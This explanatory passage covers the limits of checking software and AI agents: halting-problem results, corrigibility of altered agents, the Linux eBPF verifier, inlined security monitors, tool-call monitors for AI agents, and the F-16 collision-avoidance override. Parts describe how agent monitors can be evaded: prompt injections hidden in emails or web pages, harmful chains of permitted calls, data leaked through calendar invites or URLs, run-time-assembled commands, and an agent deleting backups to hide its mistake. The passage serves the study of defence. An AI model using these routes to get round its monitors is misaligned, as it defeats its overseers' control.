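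Even then, the check is rarely practical, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. A 40-character input takes 320 bits, which allows about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> possibilities, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. They suggest 2<sup>80</sup> cases as a tractable scale. A million computers, each checking a billion cases a second, would take about 38 years to check that many.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) addresses the objection that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita argues that even for finite hardware, no method can certify highly capable systems infallibly, completely and tractably if it must cover every possible hardware size. A developer can still give up one of the three demands. A cautious checker is incomplete, random testing is fallible, and running every input is intractable.

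Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding option, checking each output as it appears. A "judge" program examines the output, and if it rejects it, the system returns a harmless standard reply instead. This is the filter on actions from the greenhouse example, and it guarantees that no output leaves the system without the judge's approval. They note that it is difficult to write a judge that captures what people want. If the output is itself a program for another computer to run, the halting problem arises again. The judge cannot always predict exactly what such a program will do, so to be safe it would have to reject some harmless ones.

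Melo and colleagues treat a guarantee that a system halts as a starting point, because it makes the question of whether the system is safe answerable in principle. They do not claim that halting makes a system safe. For override channels, their global counter may be more useful, since it ends a run on time even when nobody has determined whether the system is safe.

### Agents that someone has modified

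Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designed an agent to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown. But an attacker might alter such an agent after its release, and Nayebi proved that no checker can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that commits a single violation if some program halts and otherwise does nothing, which is essentially the same construction as `halt_harm`.

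A stronger overseer does not remove the limit. Researchers have proposed schemes such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their answers. Nayebi showed that a checker with access to the results of such a scheme still fails in general if the agents have access to them too.

Nayebi sees three options: restricting developers to kinds of agents that a program can check, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi considers the first unlikely in practice and pursues the other two.

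The statistical approach covers only a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Nayebi defines an agent as safe if the probability that it violates corrigibility within the horizon is exactly zero, and claims that a checker can decide this efficiently. The checker runs the agent many times, adds random noise to protect private data, and passes the agent if the estimated violation rate is below one in four.

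This test does not match the definition. Given enough runs, an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although its risk is far from zero. A lower threshold would help with that agent but not with a rarer failure. Suppose an agent picks a random 20-digit number on each run and misbehaves only if it matches a secret one. No realistic number of runs would expose it. A checker could instead go through every possible sequence of random choices. For a finite horizon that search ends, but it can take far too long. A fast and exact method for all such agents would also solve a large family of search problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. Nayebi's test can therefore show that an agent does not fail often, but the claim that it can efficiently certify zero risk does not hold up.

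A test over a finite horizon also does not cover what the agent does after that horizon. An agent that behaves well for 10,000 steps and badly on the next would pass a 10,000-step test. If the developer ends every run at 10,000 steps, the test covers everything the agent itself can do, but not what its processes on other machines do after the run ends.

Nayebi deals with such processes by requiring any new agent the first one starts to inherit its values word for word. This is much easier to enforce than a general requirement that new agents be safe, because a program can compare the code that sets those values with an approved copy, character by character, and always reach a definite answer. The check works only while that code stays the same, which is a serious restriction for agents that rewrite themselves.

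## The Linux verifier, which checks every branch before a program runs

A checker can avoid the halting problem if it may refuse some safe programs, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has contained such a checker since 2014. A system called eBPF lets users add small programs to the kernel while it runs, for example to filter network traffic, record what the machine is doing or enforce security rules. An ordinary program that writes to the wrong memory address usually harms only itself, but a program inside the kernel could crash the whole computer or expose another user's data.

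Before loading an eBPF program, the Linux kernel runs a verifier that follows the program's branches without executing it. The kernel loads the program only if every path passes. Alden (2025), in *Taking BPF programs beyond one-million instructions*, explains that the verifier cannot solve the halting problem, so it must treat a program as running too long unless it can prove otherwise. This is probably the closest working example of a developer mapping everything a program might do before it runs.

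### Following a value through the branches

According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier's first pass rejects programs with unreachable instructions, jumps that lead outside the program, or loops without a limit. A second pass follows one path after another and records the set of values that each register, a small storage slot in the processor, could contain. It records a set because it has no actual input to work with.

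Here is a short program that it accepts, in simplified form. The table has nine entries, numbered 0 to 8:

```
1  n = read_byte()
2  if n > 8: exit
3  table[n] = 1
```

The verifier works through it as follows:

- After line 1, `n` could be anything from 0 to 255, the full range of a byte.
- Line 2 splits the path in two. Where the test is true, `n` is between 9 and 255, and the program exits.
- Where the test is false, `n` is between 0 and 8.
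- Line 3 writes to entry `n`. Every value from 0 to 8 has an entry, so the write is safe.

Without line 2, the range at line 3 would still be 0 to 255, and the verifier would reject the program. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* gives a similar example from networking. A program must test that a packet is at least 14 bytes long before it reads bytes 12 and 13.

A range can include impossible values. An even number between 0 and 8 has five possible values, but the range includes nine. The verifier therefore also records whether each bit of a value is 0, 1 or unknown, and a final bit of 0 shows that the number is even. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) tested a 2026 kernel version in which each register has five descriptions: one pattern of bits and four ranges, one for each combination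 of 64-bit or 32-bit and signed or unsigned.

Computer scientists call this method abstract interpretation. The recorded set must include every value that could occur, but it may include others. If no value in the set breaks a rule, the program is safe. Otherwise, the verifier rejects the program, even if the value that breaks the rule could never occur.

### A safe program that the verifier rejects

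Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that fails. It stores two records, one after the other, in a buffer of 800 bytes:

```
1  used = write_first(buffer, at most 800 bytes)
2  if used < 0: exit
3  write_second(buffer + used, at most 800 - used bytes)
```

Line 1 returns the number of bytes it wrote, or a negative number if it fails. If the first record takes 300 bytes, the second starts at byte 300 and takes at most 500, so it ends by byte 800. The second record ends by byte 800 for any other length of the first, because the program always limits it to the space that remains.

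After line 2, the verifier has a range of 0 to 800 for `used`, so the second record can start anywhere in that range. The record's maximum length is 800 minus `used`, which the verifier also computes as 0 to 800. It adds the two ranges, gets 0 to 1,600 for the end of the record, and rejects the program because 1,600 is past the end of the buffer. The record could reach byte 1,600 only if `used` were 800 and 0 at the same time. The verifier does not detect this contradiction because it keeps a separate range for each value and does not track how the values depend on each other.

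Methods that record such relations exist, but Cai and colleagues consider them too slow and complex to put in the kernel.

A rejection can also depend on the compiler, the tool that translates a developer's source code into eBPF instructions. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) includes a correct two-line program that the verifier rejects when the compiler's optimisation is off. The translated code uses a value as an address, but the verifier has classed that value as a plain number. The error message points to the instruction where checking stopped, and the developer has to find by hand the earlier instruction where the verifier lost the information it needed.

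### Twenty branches and a million paths

The greenhouse program had two branches and four paths. Each further independent branch doubles the number of paths, so 20 branches give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576. A program that does this can be very short:

```
total = 0
if coin_flip(): total = total + 1
if coin_flip(): total = total + 2
if coin_flip(): total = total + 4
...
if coin_flip(): total = total + 524288
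if total == 7: exit
```

The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* says that the verifier examines at most one million instructions before it rejects a program. An instruction counts again each time the verifier examines it on another path, so the limit is not a limit on the program's length. This program would exceed it even if each of the 1,048,576 paths needed only one instruction of its own.

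Vishwanathan and colleagues measured the growth with a similar program. With 16 branches the verifier examined 393,224 instructions, and with 18 it stopped at the limit. Their counts for *N* branches fit the formula 6 × 2<sup>*N*</sup> + 8 exactly, so 20 branches would require examining about 6.3 million instructions.

The limit keeps verification quick. When Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf*, proposed raising it to a million, a typical computer could examine that many instructions in a tenth of a second. Programs loaded by users without special privileges can themselves contain at most 4,096 instructions. Other limits apply to such things as nested function calls, and according to the kernel documentation, the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

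Most programs never come near the million, according to *Did you know?* (2023), an explainer on eBPF program size. This is partly because they are small and partly because the verifier merges paths that have become equivalent. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes how the verifier saves its records at certain points in the program. When another path reaches one of these points, the verifier compares the new record with those of paths it has already followed to the end. If an earlier path arrived with `n` between 0 and 100 and passed, a path that arrives with `n` between 20 and 50 and is otherwise the same needs no further checking, but one that arrives with `n` between 0 and 200 does.

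The verifier can also ignore values that the rest of the program never uses. The last line of the coin-flip program uses `total`, and all 1,048,576 paths arrive there with different totals, so none can merge. If that line did not use `total`, the two paths after each flip could merge, and each branch would add only a few instructions for the verifier to check. Kernel developers added merging in September 2014, three days after the first version of the verifier, and were still improving it in September 2025, according to a timeline in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025).

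The verifier used to forbid loops, and parts of the kernel documentation still say it does. It now accepts a loop if it can follow every pass to the end within the limit. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested a loop with three instructions. At 50,000 passes, the verifier examined 150,013 instructions and found no fault, but at 350,000 passes it reached the limit before finishing.

For longer loops, a program can call `bpf_loop()` with the number of passes and the code to repeat, and the kernel runs the loop. LWN, a Linux news site, explains that the verifier can then tell at once that the loop will end, because the program does not control the counting. This works like an instruction budget whose counter the program cannot reset.

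### What acceptance guarantees

If the verifier is correct, an accepted program finishes and never accesses memory it should not. *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly?* (daroc, 2025), a comment by an LWN editor, lists further guarantees, including that the program never keeps a lock it should have released and uses only a limited amount of memory.

These rules are close to what a developer of an override channel needs. A program may read a packet only if a length test lies on every path to the read, which is coverage in the sense of the greenhouse example. A similar verifier could require a stop check on every path to the valve, but the Linux verifier has no such rule, so someone would have to write it. The existing rules about memory and running time would not catch the greenhouse programmer's initial mistake of putting the stop check in block B.

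The verifier also does not check that a program does what its author or the administrator wants. A firewall program that blocks the wrong traffic can pass. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier had accepted, and the programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. The worst bug was in a monitoring program that copied a fixed amount of memory for each filename, however short the name was, and so disclosed kernel data that lay beyond it. The verifier can check that the copy fits in its destination, but it cannot determine where the filename should end.

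The guarantee also limits what programs can do. An eBPF program has at most 512 bytes of stack memory for its temporary data and can call only the kernel functions on an approved list. Most AI harnesses would fail such rules. The loop that keeps calling the model would need a cap on the number of calls. The harness could verify each piece of code the model writes before a tool runs it, but then the model could write programs only in the restricted language.

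### Parts of the system that the verifier does not examine

When a program calls a kernel function, the verifier checks that the arguments are valid but does not follow the branches inside the function. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) argues that this gap is growing. Developers who find the verifier too restrictive add new kernel functions to do what it will not let programs do themselves, and its guarantees don't cover these functions. They are like the second program in the greenhouse, which could open the valve by a route missing from the programmer's graph.

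After verification, another part of the kernel translates the eBPF instructions into instructions for the processor. A mistake there can make the program that runs differ from the one the verifier approved. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected known eBPF vulnerabilities from kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public databases. The largest share arose while programs were running and using the kernel's functions and data. The verifier and the translator accounted for fewer. These proportions may partly reflect where people look, since Chen and colleagues also found that the bugs discovered by a leading automated testing tool were concentrated in a narrow set of runtime failures.

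### Flaws in the verifier

The verifier is a large program, and it has made mistakes. *BeePL* (Priya, 2025) notes that several studies have found it rejecting some valid programs and accepting some unsafe ones. Accepting an unsafe program is the worse mistake, because the program then runs inside the kernel.

Vishwanathan and colleagues traced one long-running family of false rejections to branches that can never run. Suppose the verifier's bit pattern for a value shows that it is exactly 15, but its range for the value is 0 to 15. The program then tests whether the value is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the test as one that could succeed and narrowed the range on that path to 0 to 10. Combining this range with the bit pattern then produced a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10.

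An impossible range for a value shows that no run can take the path. The verifier reset the value to "could be anything" and kept checking the path instead of dropping it. It could then reject a safe program for an error on that path, or use up its million instructions there. Kernel developers fixed individual cases of this problem for more than three years.

Refusing a safe program usually only inconveniences its developer, but it can do harm when other people depend on the program. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident in which a machine restarted and the kernel then rejected valid networking programs belonging to Cilium, a tool that controls traffic between applications. An entire cluster of computers lost its network connections. By the four conditions, the check did not produce a safe result.

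Researchers had already proved much of the verifier's arithmetic correct, but the proofs did not catch this fault. They showed that after each branch, the recorded set includes every value that could occur. On a path that no run can take, no values can occur, so this is true whatever the verifier records.

Before the verifier follows a branch, the repair by Vishwanathan and colleagues checks whether any number fits all five descriptions at once. If none does, the verifier drops the branch. With this change, the verifier accepted five safe test programs that the standard version had rejected. It also finished the 18-branch test after 10 instructions, because the branches lay on a path that could never run. On 5,563 other test configurations, it gave the same verdicts as before and took about 1.5% longer. The kernel has adopted the check's central operation, which has its own computer-verified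 proof.

### Letting the program bring its own proof

The repair does not help the program with the 800-byte buffer, which fails because the verifier does not record how values are related. Two recent systems, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) and Proof-Carrying BPF, address this by moving the search for a proof outside the kernel. When the verifier cannot show that a step is safe, it outputs the conditions under which the step would go wrong. A separate program looks for a proof that those conditions are impossible, and the kernel only has to check the proof.

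For the buffer, the step goes wrong only if `used` + (800 − `used`) is greater than 800. The two `used` terms cancel, leaving 800 > 800, which is false, so the write is safe. The complete proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which handle conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. Cai and colleagues report that the two systems have allowed thousands of previously rejected safe programs to be accepted.

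The kernel can safely accept a proof from an untrusted source only if its proof checker is correct. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of code, which makes it far smaller than the operating system that Anderson thought too large to verify. Cai and colleagues still found 13 bugs in it. Some inference rules were wrong, and some steps accepted the conclusion they were given without checking it. An attacker could have used these bugs to forge a proof for an unsafe program.

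Computer-checked proofs show that the replacement, Keel, accepts only valid arguments, handles memory safely and finishes in time proportional to the size of its input. Keel rejected the forged proofs. Of 1,891 genuine proofs, it accepted all those that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had refused, and it was about 1.3 times as fast overall. Its guarantee still depends on the verifier correctly specifying what could go wrong, and on the compiler that translates Keel.

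Other researchers want to move the guarantee into the programming language. Priya's BeePL is a small language whose rules provably exclude unsafe memory use and endless loops, and its compiler is designed to preserve those properties. *Rex* has developers write kernel extensions in the safe part of the language Rust, so that they can rely on the language's rules instead of having to satisfy a separate verifier. Rust's rules do not ensure that a program ends, so Rex enforces termination while the extension runs.

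## Monitors written into a program

The Linux verifier rejects a program that it cannot prove safe in advance. A developer who still wants to run such a program can add run-time checks. An inlined monitor is a set of such checks that a tool writes into the program. The tool puts a check directly before every instruction that performs a governed action, so the programmer doesn't have to work out where the checks belong.

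Dam and Lundblad (2010), in *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode*, built a system of this kind for mobile phones. Developers distribute Java programs as bytecode, simple instructions that other software on the phone carries out, and the tool edits this bytecode directly. One test program was the game Snake, which could send a player's score to a server. The policy barred the game from sending data over the network after reading from the phone's memory.

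### One rule and three runs

A narrower version of this rule is that a program may send nothing after it has read a private file. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, used almost the same rule to introduce security automata. A security automaton has a set of states and moves between them as the program acts. This one needs two states:

| State | Program reads the file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
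|---|---|---|---|
| Not read (start) | Move to "read" | Stay | Stay |
| Read | Stay | No move allowed: halt | Stay |

Here is a simple game with the automaton written into it. The variable `have_read` holds the state:

```
have_read = false                    # inserted
repeat:
    choice = menu()
    if choice == "load":
        have_read = true             # inserted
        settings = read_private_file()
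    if choice == "submit":
        if have_read: exit           # inserted
        send(score)
```

Three runs show how it behaves:

- The player submits a score and then loads the settings. Both actions go ahead, because the message left before the game read the file.
- The player loads the settings and then submits a score. The game exits just before it would have sent the score.
- The player submits, loads and submits again. The first score goes out, and the second attempt ends the game.

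The blocked messages contained only a score, so they would have been harmless. The rule concerns the order of actions, and the monitor has no information about what a message reveals.

The loop can repeat any number of times, so there is no limit on the number of paths through the program. The tool still needs only one check for each instruction that sends. The verifier had to follow paths separately because it had no other way to track what had happened earlier. Here `have_read` records the only fact about the past that the rule depends on.

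### Keeping the flag out of the program's reach

An inlined monitor keeps its flag in the memory of the program it governs, which puts integrity at risk. In some languages a program can write to any memory address, so it could reset `have_read` to false. Java does not allow such writes. Dam and Lundblad's tool stores the flag in a separate class, a named unit of Java code, and only an explicit assignment to that flag can change it. A checker can scan the original program for such an assignment. If it finds none, the program cannot reset the flag on any path. This check always ends, like the search for a route around block S.

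The guarantee has limits. Dam and Lundblad exclude reflection, a Java feature that lets a running program choose a method by name and call it, because a tool that reads the bytecode cannot always recognise such a call as one that sends data. They also treat each call to the phone's built-in library as a single step and do not examine what happens inside it.

Dam and Lundblad's proofs cover only programs that do one thing at a time. If a program has two threads, which run side by side, one could pass the check and the other could read the file before the first sends its message. They suggest locks that keep other threads from changing the monitor's state at the wrong moment.

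Their policies also apply to one session at a time. Under our rule, a program could copy the private file into an ordinary one, exit, and send the copy the next time it starts, when `have_read` is false again. A developer could close this gap by storing the flag permanently or tracking copies of the file.

### A proof that comes with the program

A phone's owner may have no reason to trust the developer who inserted the monitor. Dam and Lundblad therefore attach a proof, as Proof-Carrying BPF does for the Linux kernel. The phone builds a second, "ghost" monitor from its own copy of the rule. It never runs and exists only in the notes that accompany the proof. The phone then checks that the real monitor's flag matches the ghost monitor's wherever the program calls a method or returns from one.

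Most of this verification is easy because no instruction outside the inserted code can change either flag. If the flags agree before such an instruction, they agree after it. The inserted code needs closer reasoning. In the game, control reaches `send(score)` only if `have_read` is false. Because the flags agree, the ghost flag is also false, and the rule allows the message. If the developer had left out the check on `have_read`, the proof would fail at this point and the phone would reject the program.

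The monitor added 1.1 kilobytes to Snake, a 43.7-kilobyte program, and the proof added 2.6. A Sony Ericsson phone checked the proof in 117 milliseconds. For a 428-kilobyte traffic program, the monitor added 4.8 kilobytes and the proof 20.6, and the check took 98 milliseconds. These overheads are small, but the test was limited because the two programs had only six governed calls in total.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

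Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. This is because the monitor has a record only of the steps so far, and at each step it must either let the program continue or end it. Since the program might stop at any moment, the monitor can never let it enter a forbidden situation, even if a later step might correct it. Any violation must also occur at a definite step, because otherwise the monitor would never have grounds to halt the program.

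The rule "every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, a rule that something good eventually happens. A program that never answers a request breaks this rule, but not at any particular step. Even after a request has waited a million steps, the answer might come at the next one, so the program has not yet broken the rule. Halting the program would not help, because a halted program answers nothing.

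In Schneider's example from online shopping, a monitor can prevent a shop's program from doing anything except serving a customer who has paid. It cannot make the program serve the customer, because the program can stop running instead.

In the greenhouse example, a halting monitor can enforce the rule "the program never opens the valve after someone presses the switch." This rule has the same two-state automaton as the private file rule, with pressing the switch in place of reading the file and opening the valve in place of sending the message. A halting monitor cannot enforce "the valve eventually closes," because that is a liveness property. The stop that flooded the greenhouse satisfied the first rule but violated the second.

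Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, because we can't tell from a single run whether a program obeys them. Whether a message reveals the private file, for example, depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule instead of such a rule. "Send nothing after reading" prevents this kind of leak but also blocks harmless scores.

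### Suppressing and inserting actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) explains how this extends what a monitor can enforce. The monitor holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then releases them together when they form an acceptable sequence.

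Suppose a shop must eventually deliver whatever it charges for. An edit automaton can hold back the charge until the program orders the delivery, then let both go ahead. If the program never orders the delivery, the customer never pays. Such monitors can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties. For runs that never end, the rule must hold at infinitely many points along each acceptable run and at only finitely many points along each unacceptable one.

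This works only if the program can continue without the real effects of its actions. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot hold back an email until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply unless the email is sent. The shop has the same problem if its program needs a confirmation from the bank before ordering the delivery. An AI agent usually needs the result of one tool call before it can choose the next, so it often could not continue if the monitor held back its calls.

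### Deadlines and other things a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor also has no control over some events. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three minutes.
- The system must deliver on every request within three minutes.

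Both are safety properties, because any violation can be identified at a specific moment. The login rule is enforceable, since the monitor can count the minutes after a failure and block every login until enough have passed.

A monitor cannot enforce the delivery rule by halting the program. When three minutes have passed without a delivery, the program has not yet broken the rule, but it will if the clock moves on before it delivers, and the monitor cannot stop the clock. The violation is a failure to act, so there is no action for the monitor to block. Schneider had already noted that a time limit measured in program steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

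Khoury and Hallé divide actions further, according to whether a monitor can block them, add them, both or neither:

| Example | Monitor can block it | Monitor can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a file | Yes | Yes |
| Sending an email | Yes | No |
| A delay before handling a request | No | Yes |
| A clock tick | No | No |

A monitor that can add actions can enforce some deadlines. If it can close the greenhouse valve itself, it can do so when time runs out, whatever state the program is in. Some aircraft even have a complete backup controller ready to take over. But if only the program can perform the required action, such as writing a useful reply, the monitor can at best send an error message on time.

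### What rewriting can enforce

A tool that inserts a monitor is a simple kind of program rewriter. A rewriter can insert checks that act while the program runs, but it can also examine the whole program beforehand and change what its instructions do. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider worked out exactly which policies rewriting can enforce in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. In a dissertation, Hamlen showed that rewriting can enforce strictly more policies than all other known approaches combined.

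Suppose a program must behave exactly as it would if a certain private file did not exist. A halting monitor cannot check this, because the check requires comparing two runs and the monitor observes only one. A rewriter can enforce the requirement by changing every instruction that lists files to leave out the private one, and every instruction that opens files to report the private one as missing. The program then receives no information about the file, so it cannot reveal any.

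A rewriter can also make `halt_harm` safe without solving the halting problem by inserting an exit directly before its harmful last line. Someone must first identify the harmful instruction. That may be easy for a program that floods greenhouses, but an AI agent can do harm through tools it also needs for ordinary work.

### Checking an AI agent's tool calls

In an AI agent, the place for inserted checks is the harness. Several recent systems check each tool call before the harness carries it out. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. A rule about bank transfers looks like this, in simplified form:

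```
rule inspect_transfer
    trigger: the agent is about to transfer money
    check:   the recipient is not a verified family member
    enforce: ask the user
```

A rule can ask the user, stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the language model reconsider. The rules run inside the harness, just before it would execute the call.

Wang and colleagues tested rules for three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky instructions, such as posting sensitive files online. The rules flagged 333 of its 422 attempts to run code, or 79%. In two of the 25 risk categories, the agent's code lacked the flaw the instructions asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". After inspecting the 333 flagged programs, the researchers judged 58 harmless and let them run.

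Without the rules, a household robot agent carried out between 15% and 79% of the dangerous tasks in nine of ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With the rules on, it carried out none in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule let the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, so it could pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. In eight driving scenarios, the rules kept a self-driving car within the traffic laws every time.

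The checks add very little time. Evaluating the rules took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the code agent took about 25 seconds per task and the robot about 10. Asking a person takes much longer.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The tests show that the language can express useful rules and that the harness applies them, but they provide little evidence about risks that nobody has described.

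Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, a language model, write the rules from a few examples. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in new cases, but some covered only the files named in the examples. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. The driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, but one made the car brake sharply for any obstacle within five metres, which could cause an accident.

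*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small checks on tool calls can raise the share of tasks an agent completes. An agent that makes a forbidden change to a database may be unable to finish its task afterwards, so blocking the change can make the agent both safer and more useful.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

A rule that checks each tool call separately cannot express "send nothing after reading the private file", because reading and sending may each be permitted. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that violations rarely come from a single tool call and usually come from a combination of steps. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email or web page that lead an agent through a series of ordinary calls.

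Newer systems therefore keep a history of the agent's calls, as Schneider's automata do. In *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes the sequences of calls that a task allows, and the harness permits a call only if the history, including that call, could be the start of an allowed sequence. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions as safety properties. Such a rule can require an agent to complete a step, such as testing its code, before it releases its work. A monitor that can only halt an agent cannot make it test its code eventually, but it can block the release of untested code, which is a practical way around Schneider's limit.

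The history must also be reliable. A monitor would be easy to fool if it accepted a claim on a web page that the user had approved a payment. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does not count text from tools as evidence and checks calls against trusted records instead. Developers write its rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so they can prove facts about the same code that the harness runs. The system checks these proofs when the developers build the policy, so it doesn't need a new proof for each call. A proof can show that a rule has the properties its author stated, but not that the author thought of every way to do harm.

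Even a simple rule depends on a complete definition of its terms. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others deeply buried, and that the rule must cover them all. An AI agent may have more ways, since it could put the contents of a private file in a calendar invitation, in the address of a web page it requests, or in a public comment on someone's code.

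Monitoring is harder when a tool can run code. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting deletions by searching the agent's code for commands such as `os.system("rm")`, but Python has several other ways to delete a file. A program can also assemble a command from pieces while it runs, much as a Java program can with reflection. The check is more reliable in the operating system, which handles every attempt to delete a file, however the code is written. *Agentao* (2026), a harness that returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny" for each proposed call, adds lower-level controls of this kind for commands and file access.

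### Permitted calls with a harmful purpose

Even a monitor that checked every call an agent made would not check the agent's purpose. Suppose an agent deletes last year's backups. It might be freeing disk space, as its user asked, or destroying evidence of an earlier mistake. If the agent makes the same calls in both cases, up to and including the deletion, no rule about calls can permit one deletion and forbid the other.

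In a milder case from the code agent's tests, the rules flagged 24 programs for unsafe deserialisation, which means rebuilding stored data in a way that can run hidden code. The rules had correctly identified a risky technique, but the data in these programs was harmless, so the researchers let all 24 run.

A developer can respond by forbidding every call that might serve a bad purpose, which also blocks much useful work, or by asking a person. The person may know why the work is necessary, but if they see only the command, they have little more information than the monitor. In *Sapien*, a policy can instead send a question in ordinary language to a language model that acts as a classifier. The harness can guarantee that the classifier examines every such call, but not that its answer is right.

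## Aircraft that hand control to a simpler program

An override for an aircraft has to be able to fly it, because an aircraft in a dive keeps diving if the override only blocks the pilot's commands. A monitor for an AI agent can often just block a tool call, since that usually leaves everything else as it was. US Air Force F-16 fighters have had an override that can fly the aircraft since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot.

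Three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, according to Air Force figures cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Hard manoeuvres can make a pilot faint, and a pilot who is disoriented or concentrating on a target may not notice the ground approaching.

### Predicting the recovery

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, described the system's design as NASA prepared to flight-test it. During a flight it repeats these steps:

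- It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. This path includes a short delay, a roll to wings-level, a 5-g pull-up (which presses the pilot down with five times their normal weight) and a straight climb. The calculation allows for the aircraft's weight, its configuration and the thrust available.
- It looks up the ground ahead in a stored map of terrain heights, sorts the points by distance and keeps the highest one in each distance band. This produces a side view of the terrain.
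- It compares the path with the terrain, allowing for errors in both. The pilot keeps control as long as the recovery could safely wait. At the last moment, the autopilot carries it out.

The system only has to check whether the escape route is still open. That depends on the aircraft and the ground, so the system doesn't have to predict what the pilot will do.

Keeping the highest point in each band is a cautious simplification, like the ranges in the Linux verifier. A peak off to one side counts as if it were directly ahead.

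Designers also have to decide how the system returns control. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, studies a version for small civilian aircraft. The system detects the threat, alerts the pilot, flies the recovery and ends it once the aircraft is clear. The autopilot can then hand control straight back, keep flying until the pilot disconnects it, or return to its previous task. Handing control straight back works badly if the pilot is still unconscious.

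In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, a student pilot fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and the F-16 headed for the ground. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. The student woke during the recovery, pulled harder and survived.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts come from organisations that helped develop the system, and nobody can rerun a flight to see whether the pilot would have pulled up unaided, though there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious.

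### Keeping out of the pilot's way

Skoog listed three design requirements in order of priority. The system must do no harm, must not impede the pilot and must prevent collisions. One reason to put preventing collisions last is that a system can't prevent them if the pilot has switched it off. LeClair and colleagues note that pilots often ignore or switch off warning systems that raise too many false alarms.

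The main way to avoid unwanted activations is to act late. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the F-16's recovery as an extremely agile manoeuvre at the last second. A strong pull-up needs less height, so the system can wait until a pilot who was paying attention would already have acted. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* reports that engineers used a pilot-triggered version of the recovery to find out when an activation would annoy pilots.

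The system also monitors its own integrity and manoeuvres only if its checks establish with reasonable certainty that doing so will not make matters worse. If it cannot confirm that its data are reliable, it leaves the pilot in control. This design, called failing open, suits an aircraft whose pilot is nearly always competent.

By 2009, more than 40 pilots had flown over 2,500 automatic recoveries in an experimental F-16, and the system had saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995. For the next tests, Skoog's team planned to fly at a mountain and let the system pull up. They measured each run by its available reaction time, which is how much later the recovery could have started and still avoided a crash. The first runs would leave at least four seconds, and later runs would reduce that to no less than 1.5 seconds.

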